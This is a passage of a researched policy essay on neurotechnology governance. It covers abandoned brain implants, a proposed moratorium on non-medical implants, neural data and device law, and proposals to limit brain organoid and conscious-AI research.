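Removing an implant brings new risks of bleeding and infection. Scar tissue that forms around the implant over time can hold a lead, the insulated wire that carries the electrodes, so tightly that the lead breaks when a surgeon pulls on it. Surgeons sometimes remove only the battery and leave the leads in place.

A lead left in the body can make later MRI scans dangerous because the wire can pick up energy from the scanner's radio waves and heat the surrounding tissue. In *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (2024), Okun, Marjenin and colleagues found reports of such heating and of broken fragments in research on abandoned heart pacemakers. They expect more such problems as more people receive neurological implants. Doctors often use MRI to follow brain diseases, so a patient who loses the treatment may also lose a useful test.

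The symptoms can also come back, sometimes more severely than if they had returned gradually. A few people with Parkinson's disease have had severe crises, with dangerous changes in heart rate and blood pressure, after surgeons removed their deep brain stimulators. Two others had such a crisis after they could not afford to replace a failed stimulator, so leaving the hardware in place does not prevent one.

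Removal is still often the right decision. Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications, of which 67 listed infection as a reason for removal and 26 listed lack of benefit. Some patients no longer needed the device because their pain had gone. The review found no study that systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after removal. Such a study could show how common Leggett's experience is.

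### Who should pay, and for what

Okun and colleagues propose a definition of abandonment that would separate a company's failure from a breach of duty. They count it as abandonment to leave urgent needs such as an infection untreated, to run a trial without telling participants what support they will get afterwards, or to end reasonable support before the device's labelled lifetime is over. Ending a trial because the device does not work is not abandonment if participants knew this could happen and researchers direct them to other care. The labelled-lifetime test gives companies a clear obligation, but it may not satisfy a patient who goes blind again in the sixth year of using an implant labelled for five.

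The ethicist Joseph Fins goes further and thinks that whoever implants a device in a trial takes on a duty to provide and pay for continuing care. But *The ethics of explantation* (2021) quotes an account of brain-implant trials in which most sponsors did not pay even for removal or a rechargeable battery. The main objection to Fins is that lifelong support could cost so much that nobody would run early trials. Developers disagree about continued access. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (2024), some had written it into their trial protocols, while another called the matter a grey area because participants are told repeatedly that they may not benefit.

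The cost objection is much weaker for removing implants than for keeping them working. One American study put the average cost of removing a deep brain stimulator at $12,729. At that price, removing all 15 NeuroVista devices would have cost about $191,000, less than 0.3% of what the company spent. Before the first operation, a sponsor could place this money in escrow with an independent party or buy insurance, so that removal would still be funded if the sponsor went bankrupt. Keeping implants working is a larger and less predictable expense, because someone has to employ engineers and make parts for a few hundred people at most.

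Technical measures could reduce that expense. Pacemaker manufacturers agreed decades ago on a standard connector, which lets a surgeon attach one company's pacemaker to another's lead. Similar connectors for brain implants would let patients get a new battery without another brain operation. Companies could also deposit their designs and software with a third party, which would release them if support ended. This would probably have helped the headache patients most, because they lacked parts for a device outside the body. It would help less with an implant whose software needs expert adjustment, and whoever made the parts would still have to show that they were safe.

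Rules have begun to change, mostly by requiring plans and warnings. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, care for participants who will still need a beneficial treatment when it ends, though an ethics committee can approve exceptions. Since January 2025, manufacturers in the European Union have had to give six months' notice, where possible, before they stop supplying a device if this could cause serious harm. Neither rule requires anyone to set aside money for continued care or device support.

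In the United States, ethics boards may approve a trial that has no plan for care afterwards, according to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (2024). Insurers can refuse to pay for maintaining a device because it is still experimental. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) still lists responsibility after a trial as a major challenge, and *Consent in flux* describes a similar gap in China.

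### Stopping a product without stopping support

Second Sight stopped making the Argus II before it stopped supporting it, and ending support did most of the harm to people who already had one. A regulator who wants to halt an implant can ban new operations while still requiring repairs, spare parts and software for existing users. Even when a device is faulty, removing it may be riskier for a particular patient than leaving it in, so the decision has to be made patient by patient, with the cost of removal covered for those who want it.

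Regulators have less support for users to arrange if they halt a technology before it is sold, as in the proposal to keep non-medical implants off the market, because few people are using it yet. Halting it later may affect many users, as when people lose access to an AI model.

A halt on sales also cuts off the income that would have paid for support. A small company with one product could go bankrupt within months of the halt, leaving its users without support, as NeuroVista's were. The regulator therefore has to secure money for support while the company is still selling, before anyone knows whether a halt will be necessary.

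## The proposed moratorium on non-medical brain implants and the rules adopted so far

*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a temporary ban on selling brain implants for non-medical use. The ban would last until researchers can test what the devices do to the mind, and it would not apply to medical implants. No company sells brain implants to people without a medical condition, so the ban would not take a device away from anyone.

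### Current trials and plans for healthy users

Companies are still testing implants only in people with severe conditions. Neuralink's new pivotal trial is open to some people with ALS, though Silverman notes that the company has not said how many it will enrol or for how long. Paradromics, a Texan company, is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it announced that its first long-term user, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had talked to her grandchildren by phone through the implant. A month later, according to the company, the FDA let it recruit across the United States instead of only within four hours' drive of a trial site.

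Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that China approved NEO, an implant that helps people grasp objects, after a trial with 32 patients. The national insurance agency gave the device a code within 48 hours of approval, according to Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reports that Neuralink hopes to implant a healthy person by 2030 and eventually to make consumer technology. Its president, DJ Seo, repeated the 2030 goal in May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. But PYMNTS's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Sends Human Trial Data for Peer Review* (2025) quotes Michael Lawton, who runs an institute that carries out Neuralink's trials, as saying the company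 is "a long way" from implanting healthy people.

Neuralink also hopes to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031 and earn more than $1 billion a year from it, or roughly $50,000 per person. On the last day of 2025, Musk promised "high-volume production" for 2026, but the company had only 21 participants in January and just over 30 in November. The 2031 target therefore looks doubtful, but the first implant in a healthy person doesn't depend on production at that scale, because it requires only a willing volunteer, a surgeon and permission.

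Synchron, which makes an implant that sits in a blood vessel, has worked with Apple so that people can control an iPad with brain signals. Once ordinary phones and tablets accept brain signals, a company can sell an implant to healthy people without first building a computer system for it. Bublitz and colleagues quote Synchron's aim of "population-level neural data collection" to train AI.

### The three measures

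Bublitz and colleagues want every non-medical implant to pass a Mental Impact Assessment before it goes on sale. Researchers would look for harm to users' thinking, mood and behaviour under realistic conditions, including subtle changes that ordinary clinical trials rarely check for. They would test users and interview them in depth about their experience. Academics, clinicians, regulators and companies would design the assessment together. Small companies might drop out if they had to pay the whole cost, so Bublitz and colleagues suggest public funding, with the results open to everyone.

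A moratorium would keep invasive non-medical devices off the market until this assessment exists and other concerns are resolved. Bublitz and colleagues say it should not unduly hinder medical research and development.

They also want a ban on non-medical implants for children, whose brains are still developing, unless someone can show that the devices are largely free of risk. They cite the European Union's 2022 rules on non-medical brain stimulation as a precedent.

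The main alternative is to let companies sell implants and let injured users sue. Bublitz and colleagues point to Canadian school boards that are suing social media companies for allegedly designing products for compulsive use. Such cases take years and start only after the harm. Bublitz and colleagues also argue that governments have a duty to act earlier because human rights law already protects privacy, health and mental integrity (freedom from unwanted interference with the mind).

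### What is known about effects on the mind

There is no direct evidence that consumer implants harm people, because there are no users to study. Bublitz and colleagues rely mostly on a comparison with smartphones and social media. They cite studies linking digital technology to weaker attention, unstable mood and overuse that people later regret, but they admit the evidence is inconclusive. Smartphones spread before anyone had done large, careful studies of their effects.

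The proposal gives two reasons to expect more trouble from implants. A device that reads brain activity collects data that people mostly cannot control, some of it about processes they are not aware of. A device that stimulates the brain bypasses the senses, so users have less chance to filter or resist what comes in. The longer-term mental effects of repeated non-medical stimulation are largely unknown, and results from weaker devices worn on the head may not apply to implants.

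The comparison with smartphones is weak for most of today's BCIs, which record from the motor cortex and send no signals back. If someone used such an implant to scroll through social media, the harm would come mainly from the social media. Evidence from patients supports the proposal better. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease makes some patients impulsive or manic. Hannah Galvin became depressed while using NeuroVista's seizure-warning device, which only recorded brain activity. Researchers can find cases like hers through in-depth interviews even when a trial's averages don't show them.

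*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* describes even the clinical safety evidence as fragmented, with small groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. It proposes keeping a common set of records from before the operation until the person stops using the device. Adding measures of mood and thinking to those records would be an inexpensive way to begin a Mental Impact Assessment with people who are getting implants anyway.

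Even a well-designed assessment could detect only fairly large effects before an implant goes on sale. Suppose 5% of similar people without the implant become depressed in a year. If the implant doubled the rate to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people with it and 430 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If it raised the rate to 6%, they would need about 8,100 in each group. Only a few hundred people in the world have ever had a BCI implant. Bublitz and colleagues accept that some effects will appear only when many people use a device, so they also want regulators to keep monitoring devices after they go on sale.

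### When the moratorium would end

Bublitz and colleagues would lift the moratorium when four conditions are met:

- Researchers have worked out the Mental Impact Assessment and tested it.
- Scientists better understand what the devices do to individual minds and to society.
- Countries have rules for these devices and institutions able to enforce them.
- The remaining ethical questions have answers. These include whether a company can own an implant that has become part of someone's body, and how to protect workers from pressure to get one.

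It would be fairly easy to tell whether the assessment and the institutions exist. The other two conditions are vaguer, and the proposal doesn't name anyone to decide when people understand enough. The 2015 summit on embryo editing had the same problem with "broad societal consensus". Bublitz and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium can end up preserving the status quo, and they invite suggestions for better criteria. A fixed review date and a named regulator would help, because someone would then have to explain each extension.

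It is also unclear whom researchers would study during the moratorium. Bublitz and colleagues think researchers could learn a lot from patients with implants, but warn that the results may not apply to consumers, who would use the devices differently and without a doctor's supervision. Trials with healthy volunteers would provide better evidence. A ban on sales would not prohibit these trials, but an ethics board would have to accept the risks of brain surgery for people who have no medical need for it. If boards refused, researchers would get little of the missing evidence, and the moratorium could last indefinitely with little option value to justify it.

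### The line between treatment and enhancement

The moratorium depends on separating medical from non-medical devices, but Bublitz and colleagues do not define the difference. Device regulators usually decide it by the purpose for which the manufacturer sells a product. Bublitz and colleagues also limit the moratorium to invasive devices. They admit that this boundary is open to dispute but defend it as practical, since implants tend to be more powerful than devices that work through the skull.

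The same implant can serve medical and non-medical purposes. Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, uses his to play video games as well as to send messages. Musk has said that Blindsight, Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, could eventually give them "perhaps superhuman vision". A patient could get such a device as a treatment and receive the enhancement later in a software update.

Doctors can also make the distinction between medical and non-medical implants less clear. Once the FDA has approved a device for one purpose, American doctors can generally use it for another. A surgeon might put an implant approved for paralysis into a healthy person, even though its manufacturer never sold it for that use.

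American law might allow a ban on brain implants for non-medical uses only. In 2021 a federal court ruled that the FDA could not ban electric shock devices for treating self-injury while leaving the same devices legal for other uses. Congress changed the law in 2022 to let the agency ban a device for a particular use. The FDA must still show that the use is deceptive or carries an unreasonable and substantial risk. The proposed moratorium is based on ignorance about long-term effects, which would probably not be enough to meet that standard.

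The history of silicone breast implants suggests that regulators can maintain a line between medical and non-medical use. In 1992 the FDA restricted these implants because manufacturers had not shown that they were safe. Women who needed reconstruction, such as after cancer surgery, could still get them by joining a study, but very few women could get them for cosmetic reasons. The limit lasted until 2006, when the FDA approved implants for both purposes from two manufacturers that had produced evidence of safety. It set a minimum age of 22 for cosmetic use and required the manufacturers to follow tens of thousands of women. The limit was easier to keep than one on brain implants might be, because women could still choose implants filled with salt water.

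New designs could make it harder to define which devices count as invasive. Merge Labs, a start-up backed by OpenAI, said in January 2026 that it wanted to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. If that works, a consumer product could be powerful without being an implant in the usual sense.

### Other objections to the moratorium

**People may go abroad** for implants they can't get at home, as the American neurologist Phil Kennedy did in 2014. Kennedy had developed an early brain implant, but the FDA had stopped allowing him to implant it in new patients. He paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his own healthy brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons in the United States later removed most of the hardware.

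A large underground market seems unlikely, because users need a skilled surgeon, a reliable supply of devices and years of software support. A country that openly allowed the operation would be a bigger problem for the moratorium. Bublitz and colleagues therefore want governments to agree on a common position. They find some support in Chinese ethics guidelines from 2024, which allow research on enhancement but call for moderation and strict regulation. But China also wants two or three globally influential BCI companies by 2030, according to Conventus Law, and may not want to rule out a future market for them.

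Bublitz and colleagues expect most of the world's population to support a moratorium because most people are not transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits). They cite no survey, and someone who doesn't want an implant may still think other adults should be free to get one.

Adults may claim a right to use implants to alter their own minds. Bublitz and colleagues answer that people cannot make an informed choice about effects nobody understands, and that competition could pressure them into getting implants. If some workers got implants that made them faster, others might feel they had to get them too, as athletes do when their rivals take drugs.

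Taken alone, the argument about informed choice would also rule out early medical trials, whose volunteers consent to unknown risks. But those volunteers have an ethics board to check the plan and doctors to follow them afterwards, and a customer buying an implant might have neither. In *Aden v. Younger*, judges accepted a similar check on psychosurgery for competent volunteers because the operation was experimental, hazardous and irreversible. Implanting electrodes in a healthy brain fits that description fairly well, although surgeons can often remove them. The argument about competition is more speculative, because nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at any job.

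**A moratorium would stop almost nothing today.** Bublitz and colleagues acknowledge that brain implants have no compelling uses for healthy people yet. This is also the best reason to act now, because no users or businesses would lose a product they already have. By the time a consumer implant sells well, its users and their employers may depend on it, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts.

A moratorium could still reduce funding for medical trials today. Investors have put more than $1 billion into Neuralink, some perhaps because they expect it to sell implants to healthy people, and that money pays for trials with paralysed patients. Bublitz and colleagues expect little effect on innovation because non-medical devices are still marginal. But they also take companies' ambitions for the general population seriously enough to want them regulated, and investors may take them just as seriously.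 The size of the effect is unknown.

### Going beyond the precautionary principle

In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle covers too little. In their view, it deals with whether a device is secure, reversible and recyclable, but a device could meet all three criteria and still threaten a person's dignity, autonomy or freedom of thought. Two of the four authors run organisations that campaign on bioethics, and one of these, the European Institute of Bioethics, published the paper.

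They propose to protect "Identity Integrity", which covers both the continuity of a person's mental life and the person's identity as a living body. They recommend four changes to European law:

- revise the rules on medical devices so that they address the ethical problems of BCIs, with stricter oversight for greater risks
- include BCIs in a planned law on biotechnology
- set clear criteria to separate treatment from enhancement and recreation
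- add Identity Integrity to the EU's fundamental rights

Jotterand and colleagues keep the precautionary principle as the basis for the revised device rules, and by going "beyond" it they mean adding a second test. They don't call for a moratorium. Their approach could be more restrictive in one respect, because a regulator might refuse a device that had passed every safety test if it threatened someone's identity.

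But they do not describe what evidence would show such a threat, or what would show that a device was acceptable. Many welcome changes affect a person's identity, including getting a voice back after years of silence. The Mental Impact Assessment is more useful to a regulator because researchers can carry it out and a manufacturer can pass it. Jotterand and colleagues also leave the Commission to set the criteria for separating treatment from enhancement, though they explain well that it needs them because people may use medical devices for non-medical purposes and some products are designed for both.

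### Neurorights and Chile's constitution

Identity Integrity builds on neurorights, which are proposed human rights that protect the brain and mind. One widely used list consists of mental privacy, mental integrity, psychological continuity and cognitive liberty. Cognitive liberty is the right to use or refuse technology that alters one's mind, so a supporter of neurorights can argue for or against a moratorium.

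Some philosophers doubt that new rights are necessary. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel argue that familiar rights already cover the serious wrongs, and that a right to mental integrity would forbid too much, because people influence and interpret each other's minds all the time. Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* answers both objections. The second objection matters for product rules. A right against every unwanted influence on the mind would rule out advertising as well as brain implants, so a court would need a narrower version.

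In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also directs lawmakers to regulate how technology is used on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment gives people grounds to go to court, but it cannot keep a product off the market by itself because it doesn't set up a system for approving devices.

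Guido Girardi, the senator who had led the campaign for the amendment, bought an Insight, a headset made by the American company Emotiv that records electrical activity at the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. He argued that the company had put his brain data at risk of hacking and unauthorised use. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymous data for research.

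A lower court rejected his claim, but Chile's Supreme Court ruled for him unanimously in *Girardi v. Emotiv* in August 2023. The judges held that Emotiv needed specific consent to use a customer's brain data for research, even after removing the customer's name, and that accepting a product's general terms was not enough. They ordered the company to delete Girardi's data and told the public health institute and the customs service to check that the sale and use of the headset complied with Chilean law.

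The judges thought the authorities should examine this kind of technology before allowing its sale, which is close to what Bublitz and colleagues want. But they did not ban the headset, and Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties to the case. Congress was still considering a separate bill on neurotechnology when the court ruled. Without such a law, a customer has to buy a device, find a problem and sue.

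### American laws on neural data

At least four American states have added neural data, meaning information from measuring the nervous system, to their privacy laws.

| State | Year passed | Data covered | Main duty on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Brain and other nerves, if used to identify someone | Get consent first |
| California | 2024 | Brain and other nerves, if measured directly | Let people limit some uses |
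| Montana | 2025 | Brain and other nerves, if measured directly | Get consent first |
| Connecticut | 2025 | Brain and spinal cord only | Get consent first |

These laws limit what a company may do with neural data, but none can stop it from selling an implant, even if little is known about the implant's mental effects. Their definitions also leave gaps. Colorado's neural data provision might not require a company to get consent if it used brain signals to estimate customers' moods but never to identify them. Connecticut's law leaves out signals from nerves in the arm, which some wristbands use to control a computer.

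Consent is also a weak protection if people must give it to use the product. Bublitz and colleagues worry that companies will deny service to anyone who won't let them reuse brain data. Refusing would be especially hard after surgery, because the person would be left with an implant that does nothing.

Data laws could still affect which products companies make. If a company expects to earn money from its users' brain data, a strict limit on reuse makes a cheap consumer implant less profitable.

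### Device laws in Europe, the United States and China

Rules for medical devices have more power over sales, because a company must get approval before it sells a high-risk device. The EU has extended these rules to some products with no medical purpose, including stimulators worn on the head that send electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. In 2022 it put these stimulators in the highest risk class. Manufacturers must satisfy an independent assessor before selling them. They cannot argue that a medical benefit outweighs the risk, so they must show that any risk is very low.

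The EU rules also require manufacturers to analyse psychological risks and long-term changes in brain function, and to reduce them as far as possible. Bublitz and colleagues argue that a manufacturer would need something like their Mental Impact Assessment to do this properly.

Bublitz and colleagues report that the EU has put off specific rules for non-medical implants. The clearest restrictions therefore apply to devices that need no surgery, and only to those that stimulate the brain. Bublitz and colleagues know of no country with special rules for non-medical devices that only record brain activity, as Neuralink's current implant does. General product safety law would still apply to a consumer version of the implant.

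The 2022 decision also shows how a limit on consumer products can affect science. Brain stimulation researchers protested that the EU had based the new classification on flawed evidence and had also applied it to equipment they used in their studies. A moratorium on implants would need a clear exemption for research to avoid the same dispute.

The FDA probably has a stronger position on non-medical implants than Bublitz and colleagues suggest. They describe American regulation as more liberal and say only that implants "might" fall under the agency's authority. But American law counts a product as a device if it is intended to affect the structure or function of the body, even without a medical purpose, and the FDA's lenient policy on wellness products does not cover implants. A company would therefore probably need approval to sell an implant for enhancement, and it would have to show that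 the benefits to healthy people justified brain surgery.

The FDA can also act after approval. The Debrief's *Neuralink Set to Launch High-Volume Brain Implant Production as Competitors Weigh In* quotes Florian Solzbacher, a co-founder of the implant company Blackrock Neurotech, who recalls the agency stopping a large company from selling pacemakers after problems with their leads. So the United States may already have most of the power that a moratorium requires. It lacks a public commitment to use that power on consumer implants and an accepted way to test their mental effects.

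China also puts implants like NEO in its highest risk class. Manufacturers need approval from the national regulator and must monitor safety after sale. Since May 2026, hospitals have been able to start some early research on new biomedical technologies after an internal review and registration, without prior government approval. Conventus Law says companies cannot use this route to avoid device approval for a finished implant.

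### The UNESCO Recommendation

In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO calls the first global standard in the field. It covers products from design to disposal and is addressed to companies and research organisations as well as governments, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. Countries can use it to guide their own policies (UN News, 2025), but it is not legally binding, so UNESCO cannot use it to stop a product or punish a company.

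UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) went further than the American state laws on data. It applied the same principles to eye tracking, typing patterns and voice analysis when someone uses them to infer a person's mental state. California's law excludes inferences from such data. The draft also said resources should go to prevention, treatment and assistance before consumer products. A government could follow that advice through its research budget without banning anything.

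Bublitz and colleagues report that countries disagreed strongly about enhancement during the negotiations and left the question unresolved. The moratorium they propose is meant to give governments time to settle it. Countries agreed more about children, and the final Recommendation advises against using neurotechnology on them for non-therapeutic purposes. A ban on non-medical implants for children is therefore probably the easiest of the three measures for governments to adopt, and unlike the moratorium, it doesn't depend on anyone inventing a new test.

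## Calls to stop research that might create suffering: brain organoids and conscious AI

Limits on brain implants protect the people who get them, but some philosophers want to limit research because it might create something able to suffer, and scientists might not be able to tell. They make almost the same argument about AI systems and human brain tissue grown in laboratories.

### What brain organoids are and what they do

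A brain organoid is a ball of human brain tissue, typically the size of a lentil, that scientists grow to study how the brain develops and what goes wrong in disease. They usually make one by reprogramming a donor's skin or blood cells into stem cells and supplying them with nutrients. The cells then organise themselves into structures that resemble parts of a fetal brain, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026), a report on how Britain should govern the research. Organoids have no blood supply, so cells in the middle starve once the ball is more than a few millimetres across. Even so, scientists have kept some alive for five years.

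An organoid can contain one or two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to the Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026). The human brain has nearly 90 billion. Researchers also join organoids into larger structures called assembloids. One of these has four parts and models how touch and pain signals travel to the brain. In 2022 a team transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats, and activity in the human tissue could influence the rats' behaviour.

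Neurons in an organoid fire without outside stimulus. Cleber Trujillo and colleagues grew organoids of cortex, the brain's outer layer, for ten months and recorded their activity every week. Long silences alternated with short bursts in which many neurons fired together, and the bursts grew stronger and more frequent with age. Recordings from premature babies change in a similar way. The team trained a statistical model to estimate a baby's age from such recordings, and it also estimated the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. The model only measured similarities, so the result does not mean that an organoid works like a baby's brain. The British philosopher Jonathan Birch still calls the result "a wake-up call" in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024).

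Researchers connect an organoid to a computer with electrodes that send pulses into the tissue and record its response. Software can then use the response to adjust the next pulses, so that the tissue's activity changes over time. In one experiment, a robot scanned Braille letters and turned each into a pattern of pulses. A machine-learning program identified the letter from a single organoid's response about 61% of the time, and 83% when it combined the responses of several organoids. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to living neurons for about $1,000 a month and does not require customers to disclose how they use the neurons. Cortical Labs sells a computer containing cultured neurons for about $35,000.

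A 2022 paper reported "sentience" in neurons connected to a simulated game, but the word meant only that the neurons adapted to the signals they received. Birch uses it to mean the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences, which is the meaning relevant to the argument about suffering.

### Metzinger's moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed the best-known moratorium on artificial consciousness. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create it or knowingly risks doing so. The argument has four steps:

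1. Nobody should risk adding to the total amount of suffering without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines could add to it enormously and irrevocably.
3. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to anything besides living creatures, so nobody can calculate the risk.
4. Running a risk this large without being able to calculate it is unethical.

Metzinger also assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who rejects this assumption can reply that a ban might also prevent many happy machines from existing.

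How many beings might suffer is central to the argument. About 108 billion people have ever lived. Metzinger thinks there could be no conscious machines for centuries, or there could be far more of them than people. At most a few million people, such as researchers and lawmakers, have any real influence over which happens. Companies might even have a reason to build machines that suffer, if a system that cannot escape its distress learns faster.

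But multiplying the chance of suffering by the number of copies could justify banning almost any program, given enough copies. If a billion copies of a program each have a one-in-a-million chance of suffering, the expected number of sufferers is 1,000. Metzinger does not calculate the risk this way, but the argument still needs some test of which possibilities are realistic, as Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle does.

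Metzinger wants research on suffering to continue during the moratorium, and its results could end the ban early, narrow it or extend it beyond 2050. As a start, he proposes four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states it wants to end, and be unable to experience those states as mere representations. If engineers could reliably prevent a machine from meeting one of the last three conditions, they could build a conscious machine that did not suffer.

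Metzinger acknowledges that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first creates it. Containment let biologists study the risks of recombinant DNA, but it would not help here, because any suffering would occur in the system being studied.

It is also unclear how much work the moratorium would stop. Few laboratories openly try to build conscious machines, and little would be lost if they stopped. But serious researchers have warned that large AI models might become conscious, so a company that trains one could be said to "knowingly" risk creating consciousness. On that reading, the moratorium would halt frontier AI development.

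### Birch's sentience candidates

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) begins with Kate Bainbridge, who became unresponsive at 26 after a brain inflammation. For about five months, her carers presumed she was unconscious and did not explain her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she said she had been frightened and in pain. Birch concludes that if a being might realistically have feelings, people should not treat it as though it had none.

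Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and if there is enough evidence for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. If the evidence falls short but more research could change that, the being may be an "investigation priority". Metzinger treats ignorance as a sufficient reason to stop, whereas Birch wants some evidence first and then asks how much restriction it justifies.

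Birch thinks the public should answer that second question, for example through citizens' panels. A panel would ask whether a precaution is acceptable in principle, would reduce the risk enough, goes no further than necessary, and is consistent with how society treats similar risks. It would review the decision regularly and whenever important new evidence appeared.

### Why organoids and AI models need different limits

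Birch does not think an organoid's neuron count is enough to decide whether it is a candidate for sentience. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can develop fairly normal thinking.

Birch looks instead at the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord and regulates sleep and waking. Some scientists think its upper part can support feeling by itself, while others think feeling requires the cortex. Both groups agree that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing, and doctors rely on this when they take organs from brain-dead donors. When Birch was writing, organoids had no working brainstem, so he did not count them as candidates for sentience. If an organoid develops a brainstem that produces sleep-wake cycles, or is connected to one,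 he would count it as a candidate, however small it is. Having no body would not rule out pain, since people can feel pain in a limb they have lost.

Birch suggests two possible limits for organoids that qualify. Governments could ban that type of organoid, for a set time or indefinitely, without restricting simpler ones. Or they could require a review like Britain's for animal experiments, in which researchers would have to justify the harm and explain why a simpler organoid would not work.

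An AI model has no brainstem to look for. Its behaviour is also poor evidence of whether it can suffer, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings and its developer can train it to claim or deny having them. Birch calls this the gaming problem. Behaviour is more useful evidence in animals, which have not learned from human writing how to act as if in pain. In a 2021 experiment, pygmy octopuses learned to avoid a chamber where they had received an injection of acid and to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic.

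Birch therefore wants researchers to look inside AI models for features that are important in theories of consciousness. One is a "global workspace", which makes a piece of information available to many parts of a system at once. If a model had developed something like this on its own, he would treat it as a sentience candidate.

His limits on AI also start earlier. Under his run-ahead principle, regulation should always be stricter than current systems require, to allow for what developers may credibly build next. Any company whose work carries even a small risk of creating a sentience candidate would need a licence and have to follow a code of practice that includes openness about its work. This could cover every frontier AI company, but unlike the broad reading of Metzinger's ban, it would let them continue.

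### Objections and replies

In a review of Birch's book, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that we do not know what consciousness is, which entities have it, "or how to test for it". Birch's framework is designed for this uncertainty, since a being can count as a candidate if just one credible theory implies that it may be sentient. Birch leaves out the strong form of integrated information theory, under which even a kidney organoid might have some kind of consciousness, because he considers it too speculative. This seems sensible, but the list of candidates then depends partly on who decides which theories are credible.

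Patients have the most to lose from a broad ban on organoids. Researchers used assembloids to study Timothy syndrome, a rare and serious genetic disorder, and saw that neurons failed to migrate normally. They then found a drug that corrected the problem in the tissue, and it is now in animal safety tests before clinical trials. A ban could also push scientists back towards experiments on mice, which can certainly suffer. Birch replies that a targeted ban would still allow most of this work, and the Timothy syndrome assembloids modelled only the forebrain. This reply will weaken as the technology improves, because the organoids most like a real brain will be both the most useful and the most likely to fall under the targeted ban.

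Metzinger's proposal would be hard to enforce because inspectors cannot check for a property that nobody can define. A ban on "knowingly" risking consciousness also gives laboratories a reason not to investigate whether their work carries that risk. Legislators can avoid these problems by banning something observable instead. British law limits research on human embryos to 14 days, which inspectors can check even though people disagree about the limit's moral importance. Inspectors could also check organoids for sleep-wake cycles. No comparable sign exists for AI, so a licence that requires companies to look for and report worrying features is more practical than a ban on consciousness.

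False alarms would harm people to protect things that feel nothing. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, argued in August 2025 that people will start campaigning for AI rights if systems merely seem conscious, and that this would distract from the welfare of people and animals. The harm from a false alarm depends on the precaution taken. Mistakenly banning a medical experiment could lead to deaths, while keeping a file unnecessarily costs almost nothing. Failing to recognise consciousness can also cause harm, as Bainbridge's case shows.

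### What researchers and companies had done by 2026

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the main international guidelines for organoid research. Under the 2021 version, scientists must report work on brain organoids in a dish but do not need a specialist review, however complex the organoids are. Insoo Hyun, who helped write the guidelines, said the group had "a let's-wait-and-see attitude" (Hamilton, 2025). Hyun thinks the time to recommend oversight has now come, sooner than expected.

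In November 2025, scientists, ethicists and patient advocates met at Asilomar to discuss oversight of organoid research. Unlike the biologists who met there in 1975, the organoid researchers had not paused their riskiest work first. The Asilomar Conference report advises against "premature prohibition" and says that patient advocates did not want the research to slow down. Some participants proposed triggers for mandatory review, based on an organoid's size, complexity or function, but the attendees did not set any. One working group pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research is going on. The report recommends spending two to three years on draft guidelines and a system to monitor the field.

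Britain is also relying on guidance for now. Its law on human tissue does not cover tissue grown outside the body, so no regulator is clearly responsible for organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in May 2026 that a new law would be premature, because organoids were still too simple to suggest a capacity for sentience. It asked research institutions to keep records of their organoid work, and asked funders, regulators and scientists to write guidance with a shared definition of sentience. By July, they had begun discussions, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

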